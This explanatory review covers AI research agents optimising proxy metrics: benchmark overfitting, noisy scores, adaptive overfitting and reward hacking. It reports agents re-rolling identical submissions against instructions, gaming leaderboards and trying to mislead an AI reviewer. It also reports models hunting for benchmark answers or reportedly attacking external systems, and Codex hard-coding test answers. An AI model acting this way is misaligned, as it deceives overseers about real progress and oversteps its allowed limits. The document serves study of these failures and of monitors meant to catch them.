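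The trial is also weaker evidence about the 0.97 than it might seem. Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective one, but the technical report identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap. The team tested only a single finished method, so there is no curve that could show a stall point. The trial does establish that a large gain on small open models can become undetectable in the setting that matters.

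Even a deliberately different test set may not reveal this kind of dependence. The mathematics and coding tests included problems that were harder than those in training or different from them, but methods that exploited patterns in the data passed anyway, presumably because the new problems shared those patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend that agents work on several datasets at once and that people test the results on entirely new ones.

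Some research agents do make gains that hold up on held-out data. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 20 scientific benchmarks, such as forecasting carbon levels and detecting dead trees in images. The agents had 12 hours to work with training data and, where available, validation data. A separate agent then scored their final models on test data the four agents could not access. On every benchmark, at least one of the four beat the best published result, by between 1.1% and 64.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved results by 10.4% on average.

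Counting only the best of four agents inflates the smallest gains, some of which may be luck. Still, an average improvement of 10% on sealed test data is real progress, and it came mostly from ordinary engineering such as tuning learning rates and choosing larger models. After twelve hours of this work, most agents' validation gains evidently still carried over to the test data. Zhong and colleagues had sealed off that data after agents in a pilot study gamed the evaluation on several tasks.

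### Climbing one benchmark or several

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues tested directly whether agents need several measures to find methods that generalise. The ten problems included deception, *sycophancy* (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions that someone has hidden in a document or web page. For each one, the agents optimised three to five benchmarks, or distinct parts of one benchmark, at the same time. On each benchmark b, the measure was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, which the study calls the *headroom closed*:

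closed(b) = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 40% of the headroom on each of three benchmarks scores 40%. One that closes 90% on two of them and 1% on the third scores 20%, although its ordinary average is 60%. If a method closes none of the headroom on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

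Methods that did well on this combined score generalised. For all ten problems, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The team also used that benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for each problem, then tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the response. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every audit. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had trained.

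To test whether the variety of benchmarks was responsible, the team gave one group of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the training had made the model more vulnerable. The method would have received zero under the usual combined score.

A larger repeat used *jailbreaks*, requests worded to trick a model into giving harmful help. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark:

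| Benchmark optimised | Headroom closed there by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

Chen and colleagues then scored each team's winner on the three measures it hadn't optimised: the other two benchmarks and a check that the model still answered harmless requests. For all three teams, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero. In each case, one measure improved and two got worse.

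This is stronger evidence than the prompt-injection test, which involved one team and one winning method. It doesn't show how many benchmarks are enough, or that three narrow ones would work as well as three varied ones. Some of the main study's unseen benchmarks were also closely related to the ones the agents optimised. The power-seeking ones, for example, were different games from the same collection. The audits are the harder test because they share no scenarios with any benchmark.

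A model can also score well on a single safety benchmark by refusing everything, so the team rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted methods. The most extreme of the rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described this pattern, in which optimising a measure worsens whatever the measure omits.

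Using several benchmarks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the main study, a method failed if it clearly harmed general ability in mathematics, knowledge or following instructions. Yet the score for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check missed this because it reliably detected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The team says the check can rule out a collapse but can't certify that a model's abilities are unchanged.

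### Does the top of the leaderboard matter?

A winning method may beat an untrained model even if some of the score gains leading up to it weren't worthwhile. Checking this requires testing methods from different parts of the leaderboard. The longer online version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports such a test for two of the ten problems. The team ran 100 audits on each of four methods per problem. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

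| Method's place on the leaderboard | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard achieved almost all of the improvement. For prompt injection, the middle method was 6.2 points safer than the untrained model, and the winner was 6.6 points safer. For deception, the winner scored slightly worse than the middle method, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The lowest-ranked deception method was significantly worse than no training, even though its benchmark score was positive.

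Chen and colleagues ask whether the benefit levels off but don't claim that it does. With four methods on each of two problems, they can't tell whether the benefit stops in the middle or continues too slowly to detect. The middle prompt-injection method scored 2.5 on a scale that starts at 1, which left little room to improve, so the audit itself may have been near its limit. Deception is the better candidate for a stall because a score of 5.4 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

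If the levelling-off is real, the second half of the climb in benchmark scores brought little improvement in held-out results. The final ranking would then be a poor guide to which of the better methods is safest. The climb still wouldn't be harmful, because neither winner was detectably worse than the middle method.

The team also tried using the audit as the score. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and tried to fix ten safety problems together. The overall score rose with both the size of the improvements and the number of problems that improved. A score of 20 could mean closing about a fifth of the headroom on all ten. The best accepted methods reached 21.6 on the smaller model and 38.7 on the larger one, and the agents then found nothing better. On the larger model, they made 112 more submissions in the last 80 hours without beating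 the best accepted method.

These were search plateaus, due in large part to the restrictions on what counted as an acceptable method. The agents found methods with higher scores, up to 48.0 on the smaller model, but all of them made the model refuse more harmless requests. The check on such refusals ruled these methods out, and the agents ran out of acceptable improvements. Without it, the score would have kept rising while the models became less helpful. Chen and colleagues caution that the plateaus only show where a week of search ended, and that better methods may exist.

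In a further experiment on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, again with the audit as the score. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the headroom, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agent was optimising the audit itself, so the 65% is a proxy score. The team hasn't tested whether these gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

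### Goals that are hard to score

In each of these projects, people could compare the proxy with something outside it. Amazon's loop had a public leaderboard, Smith had data on 53 proteins, and Anthropic's researchers had unseen benchmarks and audits. Without these checks, round 3 of Amazon's campaign would have looked like a breakthrough, and the prompt-injection method that closed 70.9% of the headroom would have looked like a success. For a goal that is hard to score, there may be no second measure, or only one that shares the weaknesses of the first.

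Some alignment failures have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues point to failures that first appear in the most advanced models, and to others that seemed too minor to measure in weaker models. Their agents would have no score to optimise for these failures. Anthropic adds that the ten problems in the study are narrower than those that arise in deployed models, and that audits such as Petri are only proxies for real misbehaviour.

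Other failures are measurable but slow to appear. The agents in the August study could try about 150 methods in two days because each took half an hour to train. If a failure showed up only after a model had worked on its own for two days, five agents would need 60 days to test the same number of methods once each. One test per method often wouldn't be enough, because if a failure occurs once in 1,000 long tasks, it takes about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

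This is the basis for Chen and colleagues' worry about AI systems that help to align their successors. They think alignment research may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. A widening gap between the two could be dangerous even if both were improving.

Capabilities aren't always easier to measure than alignment. Amazon's agents were working on reasoning, which is a capability, and their measure failed too. Many other useful capabilities, such as good judgement in research, are as hard to score as honesty. Some alignment problems also turned out to be quite tractable once people had built several good benchmarks for them. The worry therefore depends on how many of the serious alignment failures are new, rare or slow to appear, which these studies don't show because they covered problems that people could already measure.

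Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic hopes weak-to-strong supervision could eventually help with this too, by training agents to judge progress on "fuzzier" problems with no clear measure of success. That would require a method that works across many kinds of task. The best one so far recovered about half the gap on coding tasks, and the one the team tried on a production model made no detectable difference.

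Chen and colleagues suggest looking for cheap, quick measurements that predict slow, expensive ones, and training models to forecast which experiments are worth running. Either would let agents try more ideas on slow problems. But the quick measurement would itself be a proxy that the agents were optimising, so someone would still have to run the slow test from time to time to check that the quick one still predicted its results.

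## Noise and repeated scoring on the same data

An optimisation loop can show steady progress while nothing improves. Every score contains some random error, and a loop that keeps its best-scoring result tends to favour results that the error made look better.

### How luck builds up in the record

Suppose an agent tests one unchanged model 20 times, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The average of the 20 scores will be about right, but the highest will on average be about 3.7 points too high, because the highest of 20 normally distributed errors averages 1.87 standard deviations. This is best-of-n selection among candidates of equal quality.

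The record also climbs in steps, much as it would if the model were getting better. The second run has a 1/2 chance of beating the first, the third has a 1/3 chance of beating both, and so on. Over 20 runs, this produces an average of 2.6 new records.

| Runs of the same model | Average error in the best score (points) | Average number of new records after the first run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
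| 20 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 150 | 5.3 | 4.6 |

The inflated record then makes the loop more likely to reject real improvements. If the record is 3.7 points too high, a version that is truly 2 points better has only about a 19% chance of beating it in one run.

A loop can avoid this by scoring the current version again each time it tests a change. But then a change that makes no difference scores higher about half the time, and the loop keeps it. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how many worthless changes a loop can collect. The agents were small language models (up to 3 billion parameters) that answered school-level questions. Another model proposed edits to their instructions, and the loop kept any edit that raised the score on a set of 40 questions.

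In runs where no real gain was available, the loop still kept 13 to 21 edits. On 120 fresh questions, between 72% and 100% of these edits brought no improvement, and the most fragile agent ended up 4.9 points worse. The small size of the original test explains much of this, since a score near 50% on 40 questions has a standard error of about 8 points. The fresh questions were also a sample, so the results on them may be wrong for some edits. When ZayxShawn required stronger evidence to accept an edit, the loop kept almost none and accuracy held steady.

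Some safeguards against lucky scores have no effect. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an agent that, while improving its own code, added a penalty for candidates whose scores were far from the median of the top group. The penalty lowered scores without changing their order, and when the researchers replayed it over past runs, it never changed which candidate the agent chose.

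### When details of the test get into the solution

Run-to-run noise has sources such as random seeds in training and AI judges that give the same answer different marks. The choice of test questions adds another error, because any set of questions suits some solutions better than others. Re-running an unchanged model changes the run-to-run noise but not the error from the questions.

*Adaptive overfitting* exploits the error from the questions. It happens when someone repeatedly uses scores from a test set to design the next solution, then scores that solution on the same test set. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so the solutions gradually fit those answers instead of the task.

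Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and someone submits 500 sets of random guesses. The luckiest set will score about 55%. But if the person reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 500 sets on each question, the combined answers will score about 71%. The person still knows nothing about the subject and would get about half of any new questions right.

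In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) deliberately attacked a simulated leaderboard modelled on those of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The public scores quickly became less accurate as the number of submissions grew. A research agent that optimises only for a higher score could unintentionally cause a similar problem by keeping small changes that happen to raise its score on the test data.

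### Limiting what the scores reveal

Testing many models on the same data does little harm if all the models are chosen in advance. With 10,000 test questions, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that one model's score is within 1.4 points of its true accuracy. For a million models, it gives the same confidence that every score is within 3.0 points.

This guarantee fails when later models are chosen using earlier scores, because those models are then no longer independent of the test questions. In the worst case, the error on an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

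Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that people can safely reuse a test set if they learn little enough from it each time. Their method, *Thresholdout*, stands between the analyst and the test set, which they call the holdout:

1. The analyst submits a model or a hypothesis.
2. Thresholdout compares its average result on the training data with its average result on the holdout.
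3. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close.
4. If they differ, the analyst gets a figure with random noise added.

The noise hides the contribution of any single example. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the analyst's results don't fail the comparison too often, because each failure uses up some of the protection.

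Dwork and colleagues also gave a simpler argument based on counting. If everything an analyst has learned from the test set fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories, and each leads to one next model. Someone could in principle list all of these models in advance, so the bound for models fixed in advance applies again. Twenty bits allow about a million histories, and with 10,000 questions the margin is again 3.0 points.

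Blum and Hardt's Ladder uses the same idea for competitions. It releases a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, the best score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions someone makes. The worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies this error by about 1.26, compared with 10 for an ordinary leaderboard.

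The Ladder assumes that the same submission always gets the same score, as it does when people submit a fixed list of answers. It offers less protection when scores vary from run to run, since a repeat submission still sets a new record if chance raises its score by more than the margin.

### Why reused test sets held up

In practice, years of reusing the same test data did much less damage than is possible in theory. When Blum and Hardt replayed real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, they found little overfitting. The ranking from the Ladder, their method for preventing it, did not differ significantly from Kaggle's own.

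*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two larger studies from 2019. In one, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for years to compare models. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over to the new ones. If those improvements had come from fitting the particular images in the old tests, they should have disappeared. In the other, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

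Researchers have proposed several reasons why repeated scoring on the same data might cause less overfitting than expected. Competing models tend to make similar predictions, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer distinct ones. When a question has many possible answers, a score reveals less about which one is right. People also don't usually combine all their past scores to work out the answers, as an attacker would.

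Overfitting can still happen in a particular case. Bertran and colleagues also cite a 2025 reanalysis of automated searches for good training settings, which found that overfitting to the validation data was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the chosen settings did worse than the defaults.

### How much of the gap was noise in AIRA2

Research agents seem more likely than people to overfit, because they test solutions faster and for longer. Earlier work apparently confirmed this on MLE-bench, which has agents compete in past Kaggle competitions. The agents' scores on the hidden test data peaked early and then declined. Picking each final solution by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of runs winning a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

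In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected that unreliable scoring was the cause. In the earlier systems, each agent divided the data itself, wrote its own scoring code and reported its own score. A mediocre solution could therefore win because its validation examples happened to be easy, or because the agent had exaggerated its score.

A bug could do the same. In one competition, the task was to predict which of two chatbots a person would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. An agent's code stored these outcomes as text but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and reported an error of zero, a perfect result, whatever the predictions were. A search that relied on this score would have kept the solution as its best forever.

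The researchers, most of them at Meta, replaced this with what they call *Hidden Consistent Evaluation*. They divided the labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% for scoring solutions during the search and 10% for choosing the final solution. The agents never saw the labels in the last two parts, and a separate process calculated every score. The researchers then ran the system with and without this change on 30 competitions. The table gives the average percentile rank among the human competitors, where 100 is first place.

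| Time | With the new evaluation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 |

Each average has a standard error of about 4 points. The benefit reported in the paper's text is 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than these averages imply. The system stalled with the old evaluation, gaining nothing from two more days of computing, but was still improving at the end with the new one.

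Most of the gap had appeared within three hours. Overfitting from repeated scoring on the same data should grow as a search continues, so a large early gap suggests unreliable scores instead.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tested for overfitting directly. They chose the final solution once by the scores that had guided the search, and once by scores on the 10% of data that the search had not used. If the agents had overfitted the search data, the first method should have chosen worse solutions as time went on. But the two methods did about equally well, and test results kept rising under both. Even choosing by the test scores themselves would have added only about 4 percentile points.

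This is good evidence that adaptive overfitting was a small part of the problem over three days. The researchers describe the rest as evaluation noise, but it includes bugs and exaggerated scores, which aren't random. They also removed all parts of the new evaluation at once, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of fixing the split, hiding the labels and taking the scoring away from the agents. They caution that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

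### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues suggest that research agents overfit so little because good strategies are short. An agent may see hundreds of scores, but its final solution might consist of a familiar type of model, a learning rate and a few other settings. Dwork and colleagues' counting argument implies that a solution short enough to describe in a few words can't contain much information about the test set.

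They tested this with agents based on Claude Opus, on eight tasks that included image recognition, language modelling and predicting people's incomes:

1. An *explorer* agent tried out training methods, for up to several hundred rounds, and saw the validation score of each.
2. Whenever it set a new record, another agent compressed the method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words).
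3. A fresh *reproducer* agent received only that prompt, the training data and some starter code, and trained a model.
4. The researchers compared the two models' validation scores.

With a 32-token prompt, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, for 38 of the 41 records. The prompts mattered, because reproducers with an empty prompt only matched the explorer's first attempts. One language-modelling strategy with about 30 unusual choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but did much worse at 8, when the prompt was too short to include settings such as the batch size.

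The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results because it allows for every possible string of 32 tokens, most of which are nonsense. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it puts the reproducer's score within about 6 points of its true value for 50,000 validation examples, and within about 20 points for 5,000. It also covers only the reproducer's model. The explorer's model is inferred to generalise because the two agree closely.

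A second experiment used a variant of the Ladder in which the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten its previous best. On all eight tasks, it did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores. The guarantee here applies to the explorer's own models. With 50 attempts and at most seven records, about 14 million histories can lead to the seventh record, which gives a margin of 4.7 points on 5,000 examples. The researchers tightened this to 2.5 points or less on the classification tasks, where validation and held-out accuracy actually differed by 0 to 1.9 points.

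To check that compression fails when it should, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For some tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. The explorers soon trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts matched none of these 38 scores and failed to match 6 of the other 64.

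That test reliably detects blatant overfitting, but it would miss smaller effects. If a model's true score is 80 and the best of 20 runs comes out 3.7 points higher, the record is 4.7% too high. A reproducer that scored 80 would still count as having matched it. The validation sets in the main experiments were also large, with at least 5,000 examples for the tasks other than language modelling. Smith's DNA-pattern agents had only 15 proteins.

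Together with the AIRA2 results, these experiments suggest that agents rarely overfit a large, hidden and fixed validation set within a few days. In both studies, agents could resubmit the same solution to try for a better score.

### Agents that re-roll for luck

In 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, which works on AI safety, described such behaviour in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In each run, four to six Claude agents work on a task, typically for about 16 hours. They submit a couple of hundred findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, and can read one another's work. A separate evaluation scores every finding and posts the score to a leaderboard. This evaluation serves as the proxy because the agents see its scores and compete on them, although the team calls it held-out.

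The team uses *check-ins* to find out what the agents are doing. Partway through a run, it copies an agent's conversation and asks the copy what its goal is, in its own words, and whether it would behave differently without the competition, the leaderboard and the single winner. Another model then rates the agent from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing what the researcher wanted). The team warns that agents can lie in these conversations. The second question may also prompt an agent to criticise its own behaviour, so check-ins are most useful for finding submissions that someone should read.

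One task was to teach a model bundles of artificial concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape that belong together, without making it less coherent. The score rose in steady steps, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, thought all the agents had done useful work. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor, and that another had dismissed the public measure as uninformative and was optimising the leaderboard score directly.

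A third agent had decided that differences between its best solutions were mostly noise. It then submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, because the leaderboard counted only its highest score, so another submission could raise its position but not lower it. At a check-in, it said it would "stop the lottery-ticket phase much earlier" without the competition.

The team still considers the run reasonably successful despite the cheating, which the researcher had missed. They suspect that people who already have an impression of a run ask their AI tools to look for what they expect to find.

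In a more open-ended task, the agents came to rely on re-rolling instead of improving their work. They had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading to AI safety researchers who used it. Language models judged the post, and their scores varied widely. A debate that formed part of the evaluation gave the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. The agents noticed this almost at once and began to resubmit identical text. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

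The team tried to get the agents back to work in three ways:

- It told them to try new things. They made slightly larger changes to the wording, saw no improvement in the score and went back to re-rolling.
- It changed how the evaluation weighted its parts. The agents worked out that half the score now came from the debate, ran debates of their own on local models, concluded that the results were noisy and went back to re-rolling.
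- It gave them a version of the post that a human researcher had been writing, as a new starting point. They submitted it, saw that it scored poorly and went back to re-rolling.

The team had also told the agents during the run to stop re-rolling, but the agents ignored this. They followed the original prompt, which told them to maximise the score, over later instructions to do good science. A repeat with a different Claude model, more time and no interventions had the same outcome. One agent called an identical resubmission "a near-zero-downside probe".

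The agents could do real research when something interrupted their re-rolling. In the repeat, after a restart cleared its memory, one agent stopped re-rolling and collected data from the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish. After it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to just trying to raise its score.

A leaderboard alone doesn't lead agents to re-roll, since the team's best run also had one, though its score reached the ceiling immediately. The blog-post task was unusual because it fixed the conclusion in advance and asked for arguments on only one side. The team thinks the agents may have taken this as a sign that misrepresenting results was acceptable. A noisy judge and a rule that rewards the highest of several scores would make re-rolling worthwhile in any case, but the task's framing could explain why the agents were so persistent.

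Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures gives a rough idea of how often this happens in a more controlled setting. Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read every agent's record, including its reasoning, in sections and rate each section for suspicion from 1 to 5. If any section scored 4 or higher, the monitor flagged the record and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed it in full.

The monitor and the review identified 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent had made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the AI reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. It was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well,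 and it wasn't the one the team reported.

The true number of attempts may be higher, because the count includes only those the monitor caught. The two studies also differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why re-rolling was rare in one and dominant in a run of the other. For example, Anthropic's agents started a fresh session for every method, and most of their benchmarks didn't depend on a debate between language models.

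Catching every deliberate re-run would not remove luck from the results. Chen and colleagues point out that each winning score is the best of roughly 150, so it is biased upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the winner's score would be about 5.3 points too high. The bias is smaller when some methods are clearly better than others, as they were here, but it grows near the top of a leaderboard, where many methods are almost equally good.

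## Agents that raise the score without doing the task

Re-rolling raises a score by luck, but a capable agent may find a more reliable method that earns a high score without doing the task. This is called *reward hacking*, or specification gaming. Once an agent has found such a method, genuine work takes more effort and earns no more points, so the score can keep rising after progress on the task has stopped.

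### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI used the game to test its learning algorithms, assuming that the points would still reflect how well an agent raced.

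The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Completing the course normally could not have earned as many points, so more training would not have made the agent go back to racing.

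The targets worked as a *shaping reward*, a payment for intermediate steps that makes a distant goal easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) points out that shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are *potential-based*. In a potential-based scheme, each move earns

γΦ(new position) − Φ(old position),

where Φ measures progress and γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. If γ is 1, the payments around any closed loop add up to zero, so circling earns nothing. The designers would still have needed a reward for finishing, because potential-based shaping only preserves whatever strategy was best without it.

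### How a shortcut takes over

A rare shortcut can come to dominate during training. Suppose a language model attempts coding tasks, and its honest attempts pass the tests half the time. In one attempt in 10,000, it takes a shortcut that always passes without solving the task. After each round, the developers keep the attempts that passed and train the model to produce honest attempts and shortcuts in the same proportions as in that set. Shortcuts pass twice as often as honest attempts, so each round doubles the odds that an attempt uses the shortcut.

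| Round | Attempts that take the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 1.3% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 54.6% | 45.4% |
| 13 | 45% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 16 | 87% | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| 20 | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Almost nothing changes for seven rounds, and then the shortcut takes over within about ten more. The model leaves out improvement in honest skill, and such improvement would slow the takeover. The true result falls because the shortcut in this model replaces honest solutions. If the language model took the shortcut only on tasks it would otherwise have failed, the share really solved would stall at 50% instead of falling, while the pass rate climbed.

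The shortcut spreads faster when the task is hard. If honest attempts passed only 10% of the time, each round would multiply the odds of a shortcut by ten, and the shortcut would make up half of all attempts after four rounds instead of 13.

### Why the onset is hard to foresee

Someone who inspected 1,000 attempts before training began would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing the shortcut. If its starting rate were one in ten million, the shortcut would take over only about ten rounds later, and almost no inspection would catch it beforehand. A shortcut that the agent can't carry out never appears in training, however many rounds there are. It becomes available when a more capable agent is given the same task.

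In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt described abrupt shifts of this kind in agents of varying ability that they had trained on deliberately flawed rewards. In one simulation, the agents controlled some of the cars where a slip road joined a motorway. They were rewarded for average speed, although the true objective was short journeys. Smaller neural networks learned to let cars merge. Above a certain size, with no warning in the smaller networks' results, the networks learned to hold cars back on the slip road. This raised the average speed by keeping the motorway traffic moving fast, but the cars on the slip road were stuck.

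Language models can raise their scores in ways that hardly any earlier agent could. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two cases from 2026. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was being tested on, then searched the internet for the answers. It obtained them in two runs and tried but failed in 16 others. In July, OpenAI models under test broke out onto the internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

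More capable models don't always hack more often, though. Rogero found mixed results:

- Cursor, which makes coding tools, found that more capable models generally hacked more, except among OpenAI's GPT models.
- The researchers behind ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task description, found the same, except among Claude models.
- Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found less hacking among more capable models.

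Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of classic safety tests into text and found reward hacking in mid-scale models as well as frontier ones.

The UK AI Security Institute saw no clear trend in cheating across three successive OpenAI models in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs per model, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

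A stronger model probably gains less from shortcuts because it can do more of the task as intended, but it can also find and carry out more of them. Which effect is larger depends on the task, so a trend in one benchmark is a poor basis for predicting the trend in another.

### Opening and closing the metric

One company's coding project unintentionally tested what happens when the shortcut is no longer available. The company's app, which helps people memorise the Quran, needs a program that takes an error-prone transcript of a recitation, identifies the verses and splits the text between them. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave this job to two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments, and kept a change only if it lowered an error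 score. A blank program scored 2.0.

In the first study, the metric was open to exploitation. The agents were scored on the same 258 recordings they worked with, and the report on each failure printed the correct verse numbers. All six runs arrived at much the same algorithm. Claude then stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, when its gains ran out. Codex went on for 16 to 30 and began writing answers for individual recordings into its code. Its final programs contained 19 to 41 verse numbers each, and Claude's contained none. (The count would include any legitimate constants, so it may slightly overstate the memorising.)

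For the second study, the researchers held out 107 recordings for evaluation and told both agents they had done so. They also removed the answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. After these changes, Codex's programs no longer contained memorised answers.

| Average error (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, scored recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
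| Second study, scored recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.085 |

The held-out figures leave out one component, the ability to reject speech that isn't recitation, because the held-out set had only two such recordings. One Codex run accepted one of them, which alone would have added 0.5 to its error.

Codex's tenfold lead in the first study was therefore mostly an artefact of the metric, but its underlying algorithm was at least as good as Claude's. Askarbekuly and colleagues had recorded the opposite prediction in advance, which makes their surprise more credible.

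Progress still stalled after the shortcut was closed. In the second study, two of the Codex runs reduced the error on the scored recordings to about 0.008, and the third stopped at 0.045. On held-out recordings, the first two had errors of 0.087 and 0.079, and the third had an error of 0.088. No program contained memorised answers, yet a nearly sixfold improvement in the score came with little or no improvement on held-out recordings. The extra optimisation did not make the held-out error worse.

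The second study changed four things at once, so it can't show which of them stopped the memorising. Withholding the answers may have been enough. The study also ran each agent only three times on one task, so it is weak evidence of how Claude and Codex behave in general. It does show that a loop can still produce useful work. The best program had a held-out error of 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the company's hand-built software, which it has replaced in the app.

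### Visible tests and held-out tests

Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI built SpecBench to measure the same effect on larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The held-out tests combine those features, as real use would, and require nothing beyond the specification. For a database, the visible tests separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a held-out test might combine all three in one query. The *reward hacking gap* is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

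Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for bigger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

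The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. During one search, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It also produced a 2,900-line lookup table of answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search program, AIDE, chose by visible score, so it kept the table and discarded the genuine compiler.

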